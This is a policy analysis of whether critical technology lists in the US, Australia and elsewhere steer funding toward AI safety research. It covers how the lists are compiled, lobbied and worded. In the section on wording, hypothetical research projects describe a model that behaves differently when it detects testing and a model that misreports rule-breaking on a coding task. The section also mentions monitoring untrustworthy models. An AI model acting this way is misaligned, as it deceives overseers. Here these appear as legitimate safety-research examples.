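# Whether government critical technology lists can steer investment toward AI safety research

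## What critical technology lists are and what they can change

A critical technology list is an official list of technologies that a government considers important to national security or prosperity. Most entries are broad areas, such as biotechnology or quantum computing, and many governments name narrower subfields under each area. A listing is the inclusion of a technology or subfield on such a list. The United States, Australia, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the European Union all publish critical technology lists, and new ones appear often. In *How Nations Prioritize Critical Technologies*, the American think tank SCSP counted 112 government and private technology lists that had come out or changed since its previous survey in 2022.

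The newest American critical technology list includes AI safety research, meaning work on preventing harm from AI systems. The Trump administration released its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (White House, 2026) on 18 August 2026 (Willrich, 2026, *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*). An appendix updates the country's list of critical and emerging technologies (the CET list), which the White House had previously issued in 2020, 2022 and 2024. The new list has 14 areas, each with several subfields. One of the 12 subfields under AI and autonomy is "Interpretability and control".

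The White House attached no money to the entry. It will bring interpretability researchers more funding only if it changes the decisions of agency officials, legislators, fund managers, investors or other researchers, who all have other considerations to weigh.

### What counts as critical

Governments have no uniform definition of a critical technology, according to *A comparative overview of critical technology lists* (2026), in which DLR Projektträger, a German organisation that manages research programmes, compared the lists of six jurisdictions. In *Critical Technology*, Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing tabulated the definitions in use. Bimber and Popper, writing for the research organisation RAND in 1994, called a technology critical if it is a rate-limiting factor in a specific application, or if it is a generic technology that is useful in many applications and has not yet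 reached commercial competition. The Australian government judges criticality by a technology's effects on prosperity, security and social cohesion. The Institute concluded that criticality depends partly on what policy makers are trying to achieve.

The definition of a critical technology can affect whether a government lists AI safety research. There is a fair case for listing interpretability under Bimber and Popper's definition. If an air force cannot establish why a targeting system makes errors, it cannot rely on the system, and this limits how fast it can put the system into service. A government that cares mainly about exports has less reason to list research methods that nobody sells abroad.

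The White House's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2022) added subfields to the CET list. In the 2026 version, the White House described them as illustrations of each area's scope that "are not meant to be comprehensive". The Next Web cited that caveat in *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026), which reported that the list omits open-weight AI, meaning models whose internal parameters anyone may download. If the subfields are only illustrations, a subject can receive federal support without being listed, and listing it does not reserve support for it.

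### Lists that inform, promote and protect

The effect of listing a technology depends on how the government uses the list. Some lists only provide information, and officials can properly read them without changing anything. One example is the National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024), which preceded the current CET list. The Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, wrote that agencies "may consult" the list when they plan research, but that nobody should read it as a ranking of priorities for policy or funding.

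Other lists promote technologies by influencing who receives grants, loans or subsidies. For example, the European Commission publishes a list of the technology sectors covered by the European Union's Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform (STEP), with AI algorithms among the examples. Projects in those sectors can seek support through EU programmes.

Protective lists do nearly the opposite, identifying technologies that the government wants to keep from rivals. Export controls, foreign investment screening and research security rules all rely on such lists. British law, for example, requires that the government be notified of certain acquisitions in 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI. In its 2026 response to a consultation on the *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), the UK government promised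 to narrow the AI entry to exclude routine testing and business use. Protective lists can also affect universities. Under the Government of Canada's *Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern*, a policy in force since May 2024, a team seeking a grant to advance a listed research area may not include members with ties to foreign military or state security institutions that could endanger national security.

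The OECD's *Science, technology and innovation policy in times of strategic competition* (2023) divides technology policy in general in a similar way. It separates protection from promotion and adds "projection", meaning alliances and shared technical standards with friendly countries. The OECD also observed that single initiatives often combine several of these, and lists do too. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *2020 National Strategy for Critical Emerging Technologies* (2020), the 2020 strategy that contained the first CET list had one pillar to promote the country's innovation base and another to protect its technological advantage. Lawyers at the firm Wiley warned at the time, in *White House Strategy on Critical and Emerging Technologies Previews Regulation*, that the Commerce Department might draw on the list when choosing which emerging technologies to place under export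 control.

The 2026 CET list is aimed more at promotion than its predecessor, because the White House now tells agencies what they should do about the listed areas. But the list is part of a strategy that has a chapter on investment screening, export controls and research security. Someone who seeks a listing in the hope of grants has no say in how the government later uses it.

### The research at issue, and why firms might underfund it

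Three kinds of AI safety research come up most often in arguments about listing. The first, alignment, is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. For example, developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers. People tend to rate agreement highly, so this training can produce a chatbot that flatters its users. Alignment researchers look for training methods that favour accurate answers over pleasing ones.

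Evaluation is research on testing what AI systems can do and how they behave. In a typical study, researchers ask a model about handling a dangerous virus, and virologists grade how useful its answers would be to an attacker. Interpretability is research on how an AI system's internal workings produce its behaviour. A researcher might find a pattern of internal activity that accompanies false statements, suppress it, and see whether the false statements stop.

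The Singapore AI Safety Institute divides the field differently in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It places system evaluations under risk assessment, and the specification, design and verification of systems under the development of trustworthy AI. A government that lists "interpretability" has therefore named only one part of AI safety research, and specialists in evaluation may not benefit from the listing.

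The case for public money starts with the claim that private firms spend too little on AI safety research. One reason is that a firm does not bear all the harm it causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a market failure in which harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, so companies have little financial reason to prevent them. It also cites competition, since a firm that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

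Another reason is that other firms share the gains from research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for advanced AI, argues that exploratory research has large upfront costs and that other firms can use much of what it produces without paying, so a firm that compares its own costs with its own gains will do less of it than would be best for everyone. This is the standard reason for public research grants. AI safety research probably has both features, at least where it is exploratory. It is unclear how much of the safety research the world needs is exploratory and how much is steady improvement of known methods.

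Firms do have commercial reasons to pay for some safety work, because unreliable products lose customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to model one company that supplies a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the supplier may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of the safety it provides. The result is theoretical, and the paper considers harms such as toxic output, misuse and misinformation. Still, it suggests that underinvestment varies with the type of safety work. A firm recovers much of the benefit of testing its own product before launch, but far less of the benefit of funding a general method for reading any model's internal workings, once it has published the method.

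American policy accepts the general principle. Each year, a White House memorandum tells agencies which research to favour in their budget requests. The July 2026 memorandum, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), says the government's advantage lies in work whose payoffs are "long-horizon, broadly distributed, and difficult to realize privately", which could describe basic interpretability research. But it also says the administration's main AI programme should avoid crowding into parts of AI research "where private capital is already abundant". An official could therefore cite the memorandum to support funding safety research as a neglected public good, or to oppose funding it as a branch of a very rich industry.

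### Four routes from a listing to money

The most direct way for a list to steer investment is through an instruction to agencies. In the 2026 CET list, the White House wrote that agencies should include in their research "a dedicated focus on maintaining U.S. leadership in identified CET areas". This instruction applies to whole areas, and interpretability is a subfield of one. An agency could comply by funding robotics and drone swarms, which fall under the same area as interpretability, without funding any interpretability projects.

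The instruction will reach interpretability only if officials apply it to specific subjects within AI, usually through a solicitation, which is a funder's public call for research proposals on a stated subject. The White House has promised more detailed plans for the listed technologies, and a plan for AI might do this. Officials also need money to award, which they must either take from other work or obtain from Congress through the yearly budget. They must also weigh the instruction against others. The memorandum that Kratsios and Vought issued four weeks before the list made the use of AI for scientific discovery its priority in AI and did not name interpretability. The previous memorandum, from 2025, did name it, according to MeriTalk's *AI, Quantum, and Security Top OSTP's Research Priorities*. The newer memorandum is about budget requests, so an official drafting one has good reason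 to give it more weight than the list.

A listing can also make a project eligible for a fund. For this to help, the listing's wording must cover the research, and the fund must have uncommitted money and support that kind of project. The European Commission directs STEP, for example, mainly at technology readiness levels 4 to 9, on a nine-step scale that runs from basic principles to a system proven in use. A company with an evaluation tool close to sale might therefore qualify, but a university group with an untested idea about how neural networks work internally probably would not. The Commission also states in its guidance that STEP "is not a new funding instrument but works through existing EU programmes". Where the total is fixed, eligibility only lets safety projects compete for money that would otherwise go to other projects.

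Private investors might also respond to a listing. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in its *List of Critical Technologies in the National Interest*, expects its list to make the country more attractive to investors and to guide the investment mandates of the National Reconstruction Fund, a public fund. To attract private investment, a listing must give investors a reason to expect higher returns than before, such as a better chance of government contracts or joint investment. There must also be a company to invest in, and a firm that sells tests of AI systems is a plausible candidate. Basic interpretability research is harder to fund this way. If investors stay away because nobody can capture the gains, which is also the reason for public support, they will need to expect a buyer or subsidy before they invest, and an official statement that the subject is important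 will not be enough. Investors also have their own priorities. SCSP found financial technology among the top three subjects on lists by American investors and start-up accelerators, but not on any of the American government lists in the same survey.

Finally, researchers may change subject in response to a list. Unlike the other routes, this one can work before officials change any budget. If more applicants to an open computer science competition propose interpretability projects than in the year before, the subject's share of the awards may rise without the funder deciding to favour it. Governments count on such responses. The Australian department describes its list as a signal to students and skilled workers about future careers, and the White House wants more scholarships and fellowships in the listed technologies.

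But people have to believe that support will last, and a doctorate takes longer than the two years or so between past CET lists. They also need the skills and, for much of this research, computing power and access to the internals of large models. And they have to change what they work on. A specialist in the statistics of neural networks who just adds the word "interpretability" to an existing proposal hasn't moved any effort toward safety.

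Funders can do the same with their accounts, which is known as relabelling. Suppose an agency spends $10 million a year on machine-learning research and, after a listing, describes $4 million of the same projects as interpretability. Labelled spending on interpretability has risen by $4 million, but additional spending, meaning spending that would not have happened without the listing, is zero. Measuring additional spending requires an estimate of what the agency would have funded without the listing. This is seldom easy because, as DLR Projektträger found, governments rarely pair their lists with systematic public monitoring and often publish nothing on how the listed priorities affect funding decisions.

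## How lists are compiled, revised and lobbied

Knowing how a technology got onto a list helps in judging whether the listing caused any spending. If officials list research they have already decided to fund, spending on it will rise even if the list has no effect. A rise is better evidence of an effect when an outside group has persuaded officials to add a subject they had been neglecting.

A list usually begins with an order from a legislature or a senior official. Staff then collect candidates, apply criteria, send a draft round the agencies and obtain approval. Consensus committees do most of this work, according to NNCTA's *National Objectives, Technology Criticality, and Technology Assessment*, a chapter from an American pilot project on assessing critical technologies. NNCTA writes that past lists have often been "little more than reflections of stakeholder interests". It cites earlier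 studies for this but offers no new test, so the claim needs checking against particular lists.

### The National Critical Technologies reports

In 1989 Congress ordered a report every two years on the technologies most important to the country. Under the U.S. Code (1994), a panel of 13 experts had to identify up to 30 technologies "essential for the United States to develop" for its long-term security or prosperity, and give reasons for each choice. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) appointed nine members, six of them from private industry and higher education. The Defense, Energy and Commerce departments and NASA appointed one each.

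A limit of 30 forces hard choices only if the entries are narrow. The first report, in 1991, named 22 technologies, and the third, in 1995, named 27 areas, one of which was simply "materials". The National Academy of Engineering reviewed the lists then in circulation in *Technology Policy and Critical Technologies* (1991) and complained that some entries were too broad to help anyone allocate money. It observed that trying to lead in all of them would be much the same as trying to lead in everything.

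The Academy also found that the compilers published general criteria but little about how they applied them. It added that their consensus "may simply reflect the faddishness of certain technologies". For *Foreign Technology* (1992), Congress's auditors at GAO interviewed people who had worked on the 1991 report and on two departmental lists. The interviewees said they had considered information about foreign technology in a very informal and unstructured way. Panel members had found their own discussions very valuable, and nobody had drawn directly on the federal databases that GAO was examining.

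By 1995 the procedure had more stages, which the White House described in *Technology Selection and Analysis* (1995). Staff took an initial list of candidates from Defense Department documents, according to *New Report Provides Praise But Caution for U.S. Competitive Position* (1995), a news item from the American Institute of Physics. Committees of the National Science and Technology Council then reviewed the draft, and every agency on those committees could comment and fill gaps. Finally, a review group of presidential science advisers and senior officials approved the list. An outsider's best chance of getting a subject onto the list was therefore to have an agency raise it.

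A technology had to meet only one of the published criteria. For example, it could qualify by supporting the competitive position of an American industry, being essential to future warfighting, or directly and substantially supporting goals in the White House's 6 May 1994 memorandum on research priorities for the 1996 budget.

Under the memorandum criterion, a list can reflect budget priorities that have already been set. Suppose the White House tells agencies in May 1994 to favour a certain kind of sensor in their 1996 budget requests. The compilers include the sensor because the memorandum favours it, and they publish the list in March 1995. Spending on the sensor rises in 1996. Anyone who compares spending before and after the list will be inclined to credit the list, although the memorandum could have caused both the sensor's inclusion and the increase in spending.

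Something similar may have happened with interpretability. The 2025 memorandum named it a year before the CET list did, as MeriTalk reported. In the 2026 strategy, the White House describes its guidance as consistent with the newer memorandum but does not say whether either memorandum influenced the choice of subfields. A researcher who wants to attribute an interpretability grant to the list would first have to rule out the 2025 memorandum as the cause.

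Officials can also use a finished list to lobby for their own programmes. In 1995, when new congressional leaders wanted to cut the administration's technology programmes, OSTP director John Gibbons praised the report his own office had prepared. According to AIP, he called it "one of the best arguments I have seen" for continued federal support of technology with both civilian and military uses. But the report offered little independent evidence that the administration's existing goals deserved money, because those goals were among the criteria for the list.

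### Alignment research and the underinvestment test

One of the 1995 criteria concerned private underinvestment, the main economic argument for funding AI safety research. It required a technology to serve a recognised industry need that private firms would not fund sufficiently without federal support. The reasons the White House accepted for this shortfall were the size of the investment, a slow payback, the risk of failure, and a technology so generic that no single company could expect to recover its costs.

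Much of today's alignment research would fail this test. AI companies train their chatbots to follow instructions because customers notice when they don't, and a company can recover the cost through sales. A better candidate is research on how to check a model's work when no human expert can judge it. This research may take years and produce nothing, and rivals could use any method a company published. The size of the investment is a weaker argument, because the largest AI companies can raise a great deal of money.

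The test also omits what may be the best argument for public support, that companies do not bear all the harm they cause. The 1995 wording covers companies that cannot recover what they spend on research, and it starts from industry's needs rather than the public's. An advocate would have had to present the public interest as a commercial interest, perhaps by arguing that an accident at one AI company would drive customers away from all of them.

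The 2026 strategy contains a related principle about what agencies should fund, not about how the White House chose the entries. Under the strategy, agencies should take on more of the burden for critical security needs "where there is less incentive for private investment". The White House's example is basic research in the physical and biological sciences, but an interpretability researcher could still cite this passage when requesting funds.

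### The subcommittee behind the CET list

The process for compiling the CET list is less well documented. In 2020 the National Science and Technology Council set up the Fast Track Action Subcommittee on Critical and Emerging Technologies to compile it. For the 2024 edition, according to the White House, the subcommittee included experts from 18 departments, agencies and White House offices, with one co-chair from OSTP and another from the National Security Council. The experts proposed subfields that their own organisations considered potentially critical to national security, and the final list reflected a consensus among them. This process took a year for the 2022 edition, according to the OECD's *Critical and Emerging Technology List Update*.

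Outsiders can see which organisations took part, who the co-chairs were and what the subcommittee finally agreed on. One member was the Office of Management and Budget, which helps set the government's research priorities and oversees agencies' budget requests. Its membership is another reason to expect the list and the budget to change together.

The rest of the process is hidden. In the 2024 document, the subcommittee named only its co-chairs, not the other experts from its 18 organisations. It did not disclose which candidate technologies it had rejected or why it had accepted the others, and it mentioned no public comment period. A company or university could still have approached an expert at, say, the Energy Department, but the published list would not record it, so the lack of documented lobbying over the CET list is poor evidence that nobody lobbied.

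The timing of new editions is also hard to predict. The subcommittee was supposed to update the list at least every two years, but the gaps between editions have been 16, 24 and 30 months. A group that had prepared for a new edition in February 2026 would have had to wait until August.

In the August edition, the White House did not mention the subcommittee or explain how it had selected the entries. It set a stricter standard than the 2024 list, which covered technologies that were "potentially significant" to national security. The new list covers those that "are or may become critically important". The number of areas fell from 18 to 14. Advanced cloud services, batteries and gas turbine engines are among the subjects that no longer have their own entries, as the digital policy project CADE noted in *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security*. Renewable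 energy was also dropped, while nuclear energy now has its own area. The arrival of a new administration is a more likely cause of that change than technical developments over 30 months.

No draft of the list was published, so public objections came after its release. The Next Web reported that Patrick Tucker of the news site Nextgov called the omission of open-weight AI a huge oversight.

### Australia's public consultation

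In August 2022 Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, opened a six-week consultation on revising the country's first list, which dated from 2021 and had 63 technologies. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources later reported that it had held 15 open roundtables with 195 participants and received 205 written submissions. Industry sent 81 of the submissions, universities and research organisations 46, Australia's overseas posts 33 (as cables), state and federal government bodies 28, individuals 11, and non-government and community organisations only six.

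Most people who suggested changes wanted to add technologies. Carbon capture received the most recommendations, followed by storage for renewable energy, and many participants called semiconductors a strategic gap. Many also complained that the list was already too long. They said its length sent investors mixed signals, because it was unclear which technologies mattered most or whether a listed technology would face more regulation.

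The department published its revision on 19 May 2023. It replaced the 63 technologies with seven broad fields, illustrated by 37 examples, including semiconductor design and manufacture, emissions reduction, advanced energy storage and large-scale renewable generation. Those who had asked for these entries got roughly what they wanted, but it is less clear that their requests were the reason. The 2021 list already had an energy category, and Husic, who took office only in June 2022, had his own priorities.

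Other requests failed. In its *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2022), the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia asked for "social technologies" to be included, but the revised list has none. The trade group Animal Medicines Australia argued for including technologies used on farm animals and pets. The new examples include vaccines and novel medicines, but nothing specific to animals. Participants had also recommended recycling technologies, which do not appear.

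Some participants in Australia's consultation cared more about how the list would be used than about what was on it. The law firm Mallesons warned in *Should we lock them up?* that foreign investment and export rules might unduly restrict the listed technologies. Participants raised similar fears, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources now states that it will not use the list "to regulate or control the technologies". Groups that help compile a list can therefore sometimes win a promise about how the government will use it, though this promise may not last, because the department has also said that it may revisit the list's purpose.

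There is no sign that AI safety groups influenced the revision. The category that included AI drew 58 recommendations, but the department's report mentions no request about AI safety. The report does not name the organisations that made submissions, so a safety group could have taken part. The three AI examples on the 2023 list cover machine learning, algorithms and chips, and language processing.

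A request for alignment funding did reach the Australian government, but it was dated July 2023, two months after the department published its revised list. In *Submission to government* (2023), a member of the public called for incentives for companies and researchers to work on alignment, more support for AI safety research, and a national laboratory to monitor AI systems in use. The outcome doesn't show that officials would have refused an AI safety entry if someone had asked for one in time.

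During the consultation, the department also asked organisations whether the list affected their decisions. It heard that venture capital firms were using the list to choose companies and universities were using it to guide their research. The department gave no figures, though, and people who want a technology listed have an incentive to tell the government that listings matter.

### Critical minerals and the effect of money

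Neither the CET list nor the Australian list comes with its own funding. If money attracts lobbying, there should be more lobbying over the United States critical minerals list, which covers raw materials such as lithium and cobalt. Adding a mineral to that list makes projects eligible for billions of dollars in federal incentives and for faster permits (Northey, 2025, *Met coal, uranium and copper are now 'critical' minerals*). Possible benefits include tax credits, according to *U.S. Finalizes 2025 Critical Minerals List*, from the news aggregator Particle News. The list also determines which minerals a federal trade investigation covers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Copper and Silver Join Revamped US List of Critical Minerals* (2025).

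The number of submissions doesn't support the idea. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Final 2025 List of Critical Minerals* (2025) reports 163 public comments on the draft list, fewer than the 205 submissions in Australia. But the comparison is crude, because the Americans had 30 days and the Australians six weeks, the subjects were different, and a single comment can come from an association that represents a whole industry. Comparing the comments on the minerals list before and after Congress attached benefits to it would be more informative.

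Who got involved is a better sign. The copper industry's trade association ran a campaign called #CopperIsCritical, which it mentioned when it welcomed the result in MINING.COM's *USGS officially adds copper, silver to critical minerals list*. Members of Congress sent comments. President Trump ordered the Interior Department in January 2025 to consider uranium, and in April to determine whether the coal used in steelmaking qualified. Money may well have attracted some of this attention, although mining and energy companies are experienced lobbyists anyway and the president had political reasons to favour coal.

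The minerals process is unusually good for studying influence, because the law requires the government to publish a draft and invite comments. The U.S. Geological Survey first modeled more than 1,200 disruptions to the supply of 84 minerals and estimated the damage to 402 industries and to the whole economy. It also checked whether the country depended on a single domestic producer. On this basis it proposed 54 minerals in August 2025. Copper was one of them, so the copper campaign may have made no difference. The final list in November had 60 minerals, and the six extra ones were added for the following reasons.

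| Mineral | Who made the case | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Arsenic, tellurium | Department of War | Importance for national security |
| Metallurgical coal, uranium | Department of Energy | Use in steel, energy and defence |
| Phosphate | Department of Agriculture | Food security |
| Boron | Public commenters | Vulnerable supply chain |

Government departments thus accounted for five of the six. They could do this because the law lets the interior secretary add a mineral that another agency considers vital to defence or national security, even if it fails the usual criteria. The Interior Department had also invited comments on uranium and metallurgical coal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Interior Department adds coal and copper to critical mineral list*. Both minerals had a large advantage over those that no senior official had mentioned, because each had a presidential order behind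 it.

Boron is the exception. The Survey could not model the supply of ferroboron, a boron alloy used in steelmaking, but it received new information about boron during the comment period. China controls some 70 to 80 percent of the ferroboron market, about the same as its share for three other alloys. In the Survey's model, disruptions to the supply of those three did enough damage to justify listing them, so the Survey reasoned that boron belonged on the list too. The commenters had supplied facts the agency could use in its own method, rather than just saying their product was important.

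### How entries vanish

New leadership can quickly remove entries from a list. The Pentagon keeps a list of critical technology areas separate from the CET list. It had 11 areas during Trump's first term, and Heidi Shyu, the research chief under President Biden, expanded it to 14 in 2022. Her successor, Emil Michael, cut it to six in November 2025. He explained that "14 priorities, in truth, means no priorities at all," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Research Chief Tightens List of Top Technology Priorities*.

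*Department of Defense Narrows R&D Priorities List* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that Michael said he wanted to end the habit of each new research chief adding areas to the list. He also wanted technologies that the Pentagon could deliver soon, and was content to leave long-term innovation to its research agency DARPA and basic research to universities. The new list dropped microelectronics, advanced materials, space technology and renewable energy. It also replaced "Trusted AI and autonomy" with "Applied artificial intelligence", an area about using AI in command and control. A preference for quick results is bad for basic interpretability research, which may take many years to produce anything the military can use.

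Areas dropped from a list can keep their funding. Michael said that areas off the list would still have "effort and budget behind them", and his office merged some of them into new areas. For example, future wireless networks and integrated sensing became part of an area called quantum and battlefield information dominance. A former official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the new AI area could also be read as including microelectronics and software.

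A place on the list had not guaranteed control of a budget, either. A former official recalled that during Trump's first term, most of the directors in charge of the listed areas had "roadmaps, but not money", and that some of the people who did control budgets refused to carry out the roadmaps. Another former official said some of the old entries, such as 5G, had been pet projects of Pentagon leaders. An entry that depends on one leader's enthusiasm is likely to be dropped when that leader leaves.

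Governments can also drop whole lists. Congress asked for a fourth National Critical Technologies report, but the administration chose not to update the list. Instead, RAND researchers interviewed managers at 39 firms about what makes a technology critical, as Popper (1998) described in *Critical Technologies*. The law that created the panel expired at the end of 2000.

### Where an outside group can intervene

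The earliest chance to influence a list is when legislators write its mandate. They can decide whether to have a list, what criteria it will use and whether the public may comment. They can also write technologies into the law. According to NNCTA, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 names a set of key technologies and requires a directorate of the National Science Foundation to update the list every year. A group that cannot find a way into the CET process could ask Congress to amend the act, although legislation is slow and every other industry can make the same request.

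If a list tends to follow existing priorities, a group may do better to seek a place in the priorities memorandum first. The memorandum comes out yearly, so a group that fails loses less time. A group that succeeds may later get its CET entry without asking for it.

The minerals case suggests that the most effective allies are agencies. For AI safety research, this probably means finding officials who need it for their own work, such as those who must certify that an autonomous vehicle is safe to use. Officials have reason to be wary of researchers who argue for their own field because, as NNCTA pointed out, the people who know a new technology best often have a stake in it. An interpretability researcher will be more convincing with a record of systems that an agency could not use because nobody could explain their errors, which would be the closest equivalent to the facts about boron.

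A public comment period is the most open way to influence a list, but only some lists have one, and the evidence that commenting works is modest. Boron is the clearest success. Australia's consultation probably helped shorten the list and produce the promise not to regulate, but its effect on individual entries is uncertain.

Advocates can also lobby after publication, while officials write the more detailed plans due to follow the 2026 list. The White House wants these plans to account for rivals' moves and countermoves, so a proposal for interpretability research would have to explain how it helps the United States compete. The White House also wants federal advisory groups to use their expertise to help carry out the strategy, which gives outside scientists a formal way to contribute. Their influence will be limited, because the White House has told agencies that such groups can advise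 but cannot impose requirements on programmes.

In none of these examples did an outside group get AI safety research onto a list. "Interpretability and control" may have been listed because of such a group, an agency with a practical need, or the 2025 memorandum, but the White House has not published enough about the selection for outsiders to tell.

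## How AI safety research is worded on the lists

An official deciding whether a project falls under a listing may have only three or four words to go on. Every edition of the CET list that includes AI safety research has worded it differently.

### The AI entries on four CET lists

The first edition, an annex to the White House's *National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020), listed "Artificial Intelligence" as one of 20 areas, all without subfields. The White House added subfields in 2022. The table below groups similar subfields, so their order differs from the original lists.

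| Subject | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the area | Artificial Intelligence | Artificial Intelligence | Artificial Intelligence | Artificial intelligence and autonomy |
| Safety and security | – | Safe and/or secure AI | AI assurance and assessment techniques; Technologies for improving AI safety, trust, security, and responsible use | Interpretability and control; Adversarial robustness and AI security |
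| Learning methods | – | Machine learning; Deep learning; Reinforcement learning | Machine learning; Deep learning; Reinforcement learning | Distributed and privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Perception | – | Sensory perception and recognition | Sensory perception and recognition | Perception, recognition, and sensor fusion |
| Reasoning | – | Planning, reasoning, and decision making | Planning, reasoning, and decision making | Planning, reasoning, and decision-making |
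| Large models | – | – | Foundation models; Generative AI systems, multimodal and large language models | Foundation models, including large language, multimodal, and world systems |
| Training data | – | – | Synthetic data approaches for training, tuning, and testing | – |
| Future methods | – | Next-generation AI | – | Techniques to enable next-generation AI systems, such as continual learning |
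| Autonomy | Separate area | Separate area | Separate area, including "Autonomous command and control" | Autonomous systems for surface, air, maritime, space, and cyber domains; Robotics and embodied intelligence; Autonomous command and control; Multi-agent systems and swarm intelligence; Autonomous agent identification and authentication |

The subfield "safe and/or secure AI" was an odd fit with the rest of the 2022 list. The White House said it had tried to name core technologies rather than "performance characteristics", and safety looks more like a characteristic of an AI system than a technology. It also left out responsible development, which it regarded as an objective for every area, and test and evaluation infrastructure, which it regarded as support for the technologies, though it called both critical. It didn't explain the apparent exception for safety.

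In 2024 the White House replaced this subfield with two longer ones, one for methods of assessing AI systems and one for technologies that make them safer. It also removed the remark about test and evaluation infrastructure and said that the list now sometimes referred to supporting technologies.

The list in the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) omits both of these subfields. None of its 12 subfields under AI and autonomy mentions safety, trust or assessment, although "Testing" is a subfield of hypersonics. The nearest replacements are "Interpretability and control" and "Adversarial robustness and AI security", which concerns attempts to trick, corrupt or steal AI systems. Interpretability researchers gained from the change because no earlier edition had named their subject, while evaluation specialists lost an entry that described their work almost exactly.

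The Trump administration does not object to testing AI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, has sections headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" and "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem". Two months later, the priorities memorandum, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025), emphasised "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" and separately called for better methods of AI evaluation and measurement.

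The CET list thus includes interpretability but not evaluation. The compilers may have seen evaluation as a supporting activity, as their predecessors did in 2022, or they may have left it for the forthcoming, more detailed AI plan. The Next Web argued that this plan will show whether the White House omitted open-weight AI on purpose, and the plan will show the same for evaluation.

### Which projects each wording covers

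Three hypothetical projects show how much depends on the wording. In the first, researchers study a model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable ideas. They look for a feature that becomes active when the model detects that it is being tested, then suppress that feature and see whether the model behaves differently.

The second project tests for deceptive behaviour. Researchers give a model a programming task that it can finish only by breaking a rule. They then ask the model how it did the work and compare its answer with a log of its actions.

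In the third, engineers train a military drone's software to obey an operator's order to abandon an attack and return, even a few seconds before the drone reaches the target.

Officials also need a rule for deciding which projects fall under an entry. The 2026 strategy doesn't contain one, but the Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* has one for Canada's list of sensitive research areas. A grant project counts if it aims to generate knowledge that helps develop a listed technology, so a biologist who uses a language model to sort papers is not doing AI research. The next table applies this rule to the American wordings.

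| Wording | Study of internal features | Test for deception | Obedient drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe and/or secure AI" (2022) | Yes, if the aim is safety | Probably | Yes |
| "AI assurance and assessment techniques" (2024) | Only as a way of assessing models | Yes | Only the part that verifies obedience |
| "Technologies for improving AI safety, trust, security, and responsible use" (2024) | Yes, if the aim is safety | Probably | Yes |
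| "Interpretability and control" (2026) | Yes | Depends on the meaning of "control" | Yes |
| "Adversarial robustness and AI security" (2026) | No | Only if an attacker caused the deception | Only for resisting false commands |

The 2022 wording is the broadest and least demanding. Because of the "and/or", an agency could satisfy it entirely with security work, such as encrypting a model's parameters to prevent theft. The longer of the 2024 entries is nearly as loose. "Trust" covers labels for AI-generated pictures, and "responsible use" covers software that stops office workers from pasting customer records into a chatbot. Both are useful, but neither helps detect whether a model is deceiving its developers.

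The test for deception is only probably covered by the two general safety wordings, because it finds a fault without fixing it, and a strict official could say that this doesn't make anything safer. In 2024 the entry on assessment removed this doubt, and the two entries together covered all three projects. They would also have covered a new training method that makes models more honest.

That training method has a weaker case for qualifying in 2026. It qualifies only if "control" has a broad meaning, because it is not interpretability and has nothing to do with attackers. The same is true of most alignment research.

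Some researchers could also seek funding under the security entry. A team that studies deception could deliberately build deceptive behaviour into a model, as a hostile programmer might, and then apply for an AI security grant. This can be good science, since the team knows what its test should find. But if the team cares mainly about deception that arises by accident in training, it has chosen its experiment to fit the list's wording rather than its own research question.

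### Two meanings of "control"

Engineers use "control" to mean making a machine follow a desired course, as an autopilot does. In discussions of AI policy, the word often means that people can direct, correct or stop an AI system. AI safety researchers also use it more specifically for precautions that limit the harm a model can do even if it is untrustworthy, such as having a second model monitor its actions.

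If "control" means human oversight, it covers all three projects. The study of internal features could help overseers spot when a model is behaving well only because it has detected that it is being tested. The test for deception lets them determine whether they can believe the model's reports, and the drone project keeps a weapon under its operator's command.

If "control" has its engineering meaning, it covers only the drone. The study of internal features still qualifies as interpretability, but the test for deception qualifies under neither term. An agency could then spend its entire budget for "Interpretability and control" on flight software and still comply with the wording.

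Some evidence supports the engineering meaning of "control". In the July 2026 priorities memorandum, Kratsios and Vought listed "control of complex systems" among the engineering sciences, next to guidance and navigation, and included the mathematics of control among the subjects agencies should fund. The CET list has "Aerodynamics and control" under hypersonics. The list is also part of a strategy about military advantage, and AI now shares an area with drones.

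The history of the phrase suggests otherwise. The Action Plan had grouped interpretability, control and robustness a year earlier, and the 2025 memorandum referred to the controllability and steerability of "AI systems" in general. The drone project is also listed elsewhere, under autonomous systems for the air, so the compilers did not need a second entry for it. "Autonomous command and control" is weaker evidence, because it could refer to software that directs forces rather than software that follows commands.

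The compilers probably meant the broader sense. But nothing in the strategy rules out the narrower one, so an official who needs to fund a drone programme can adopt it without misreading the text.

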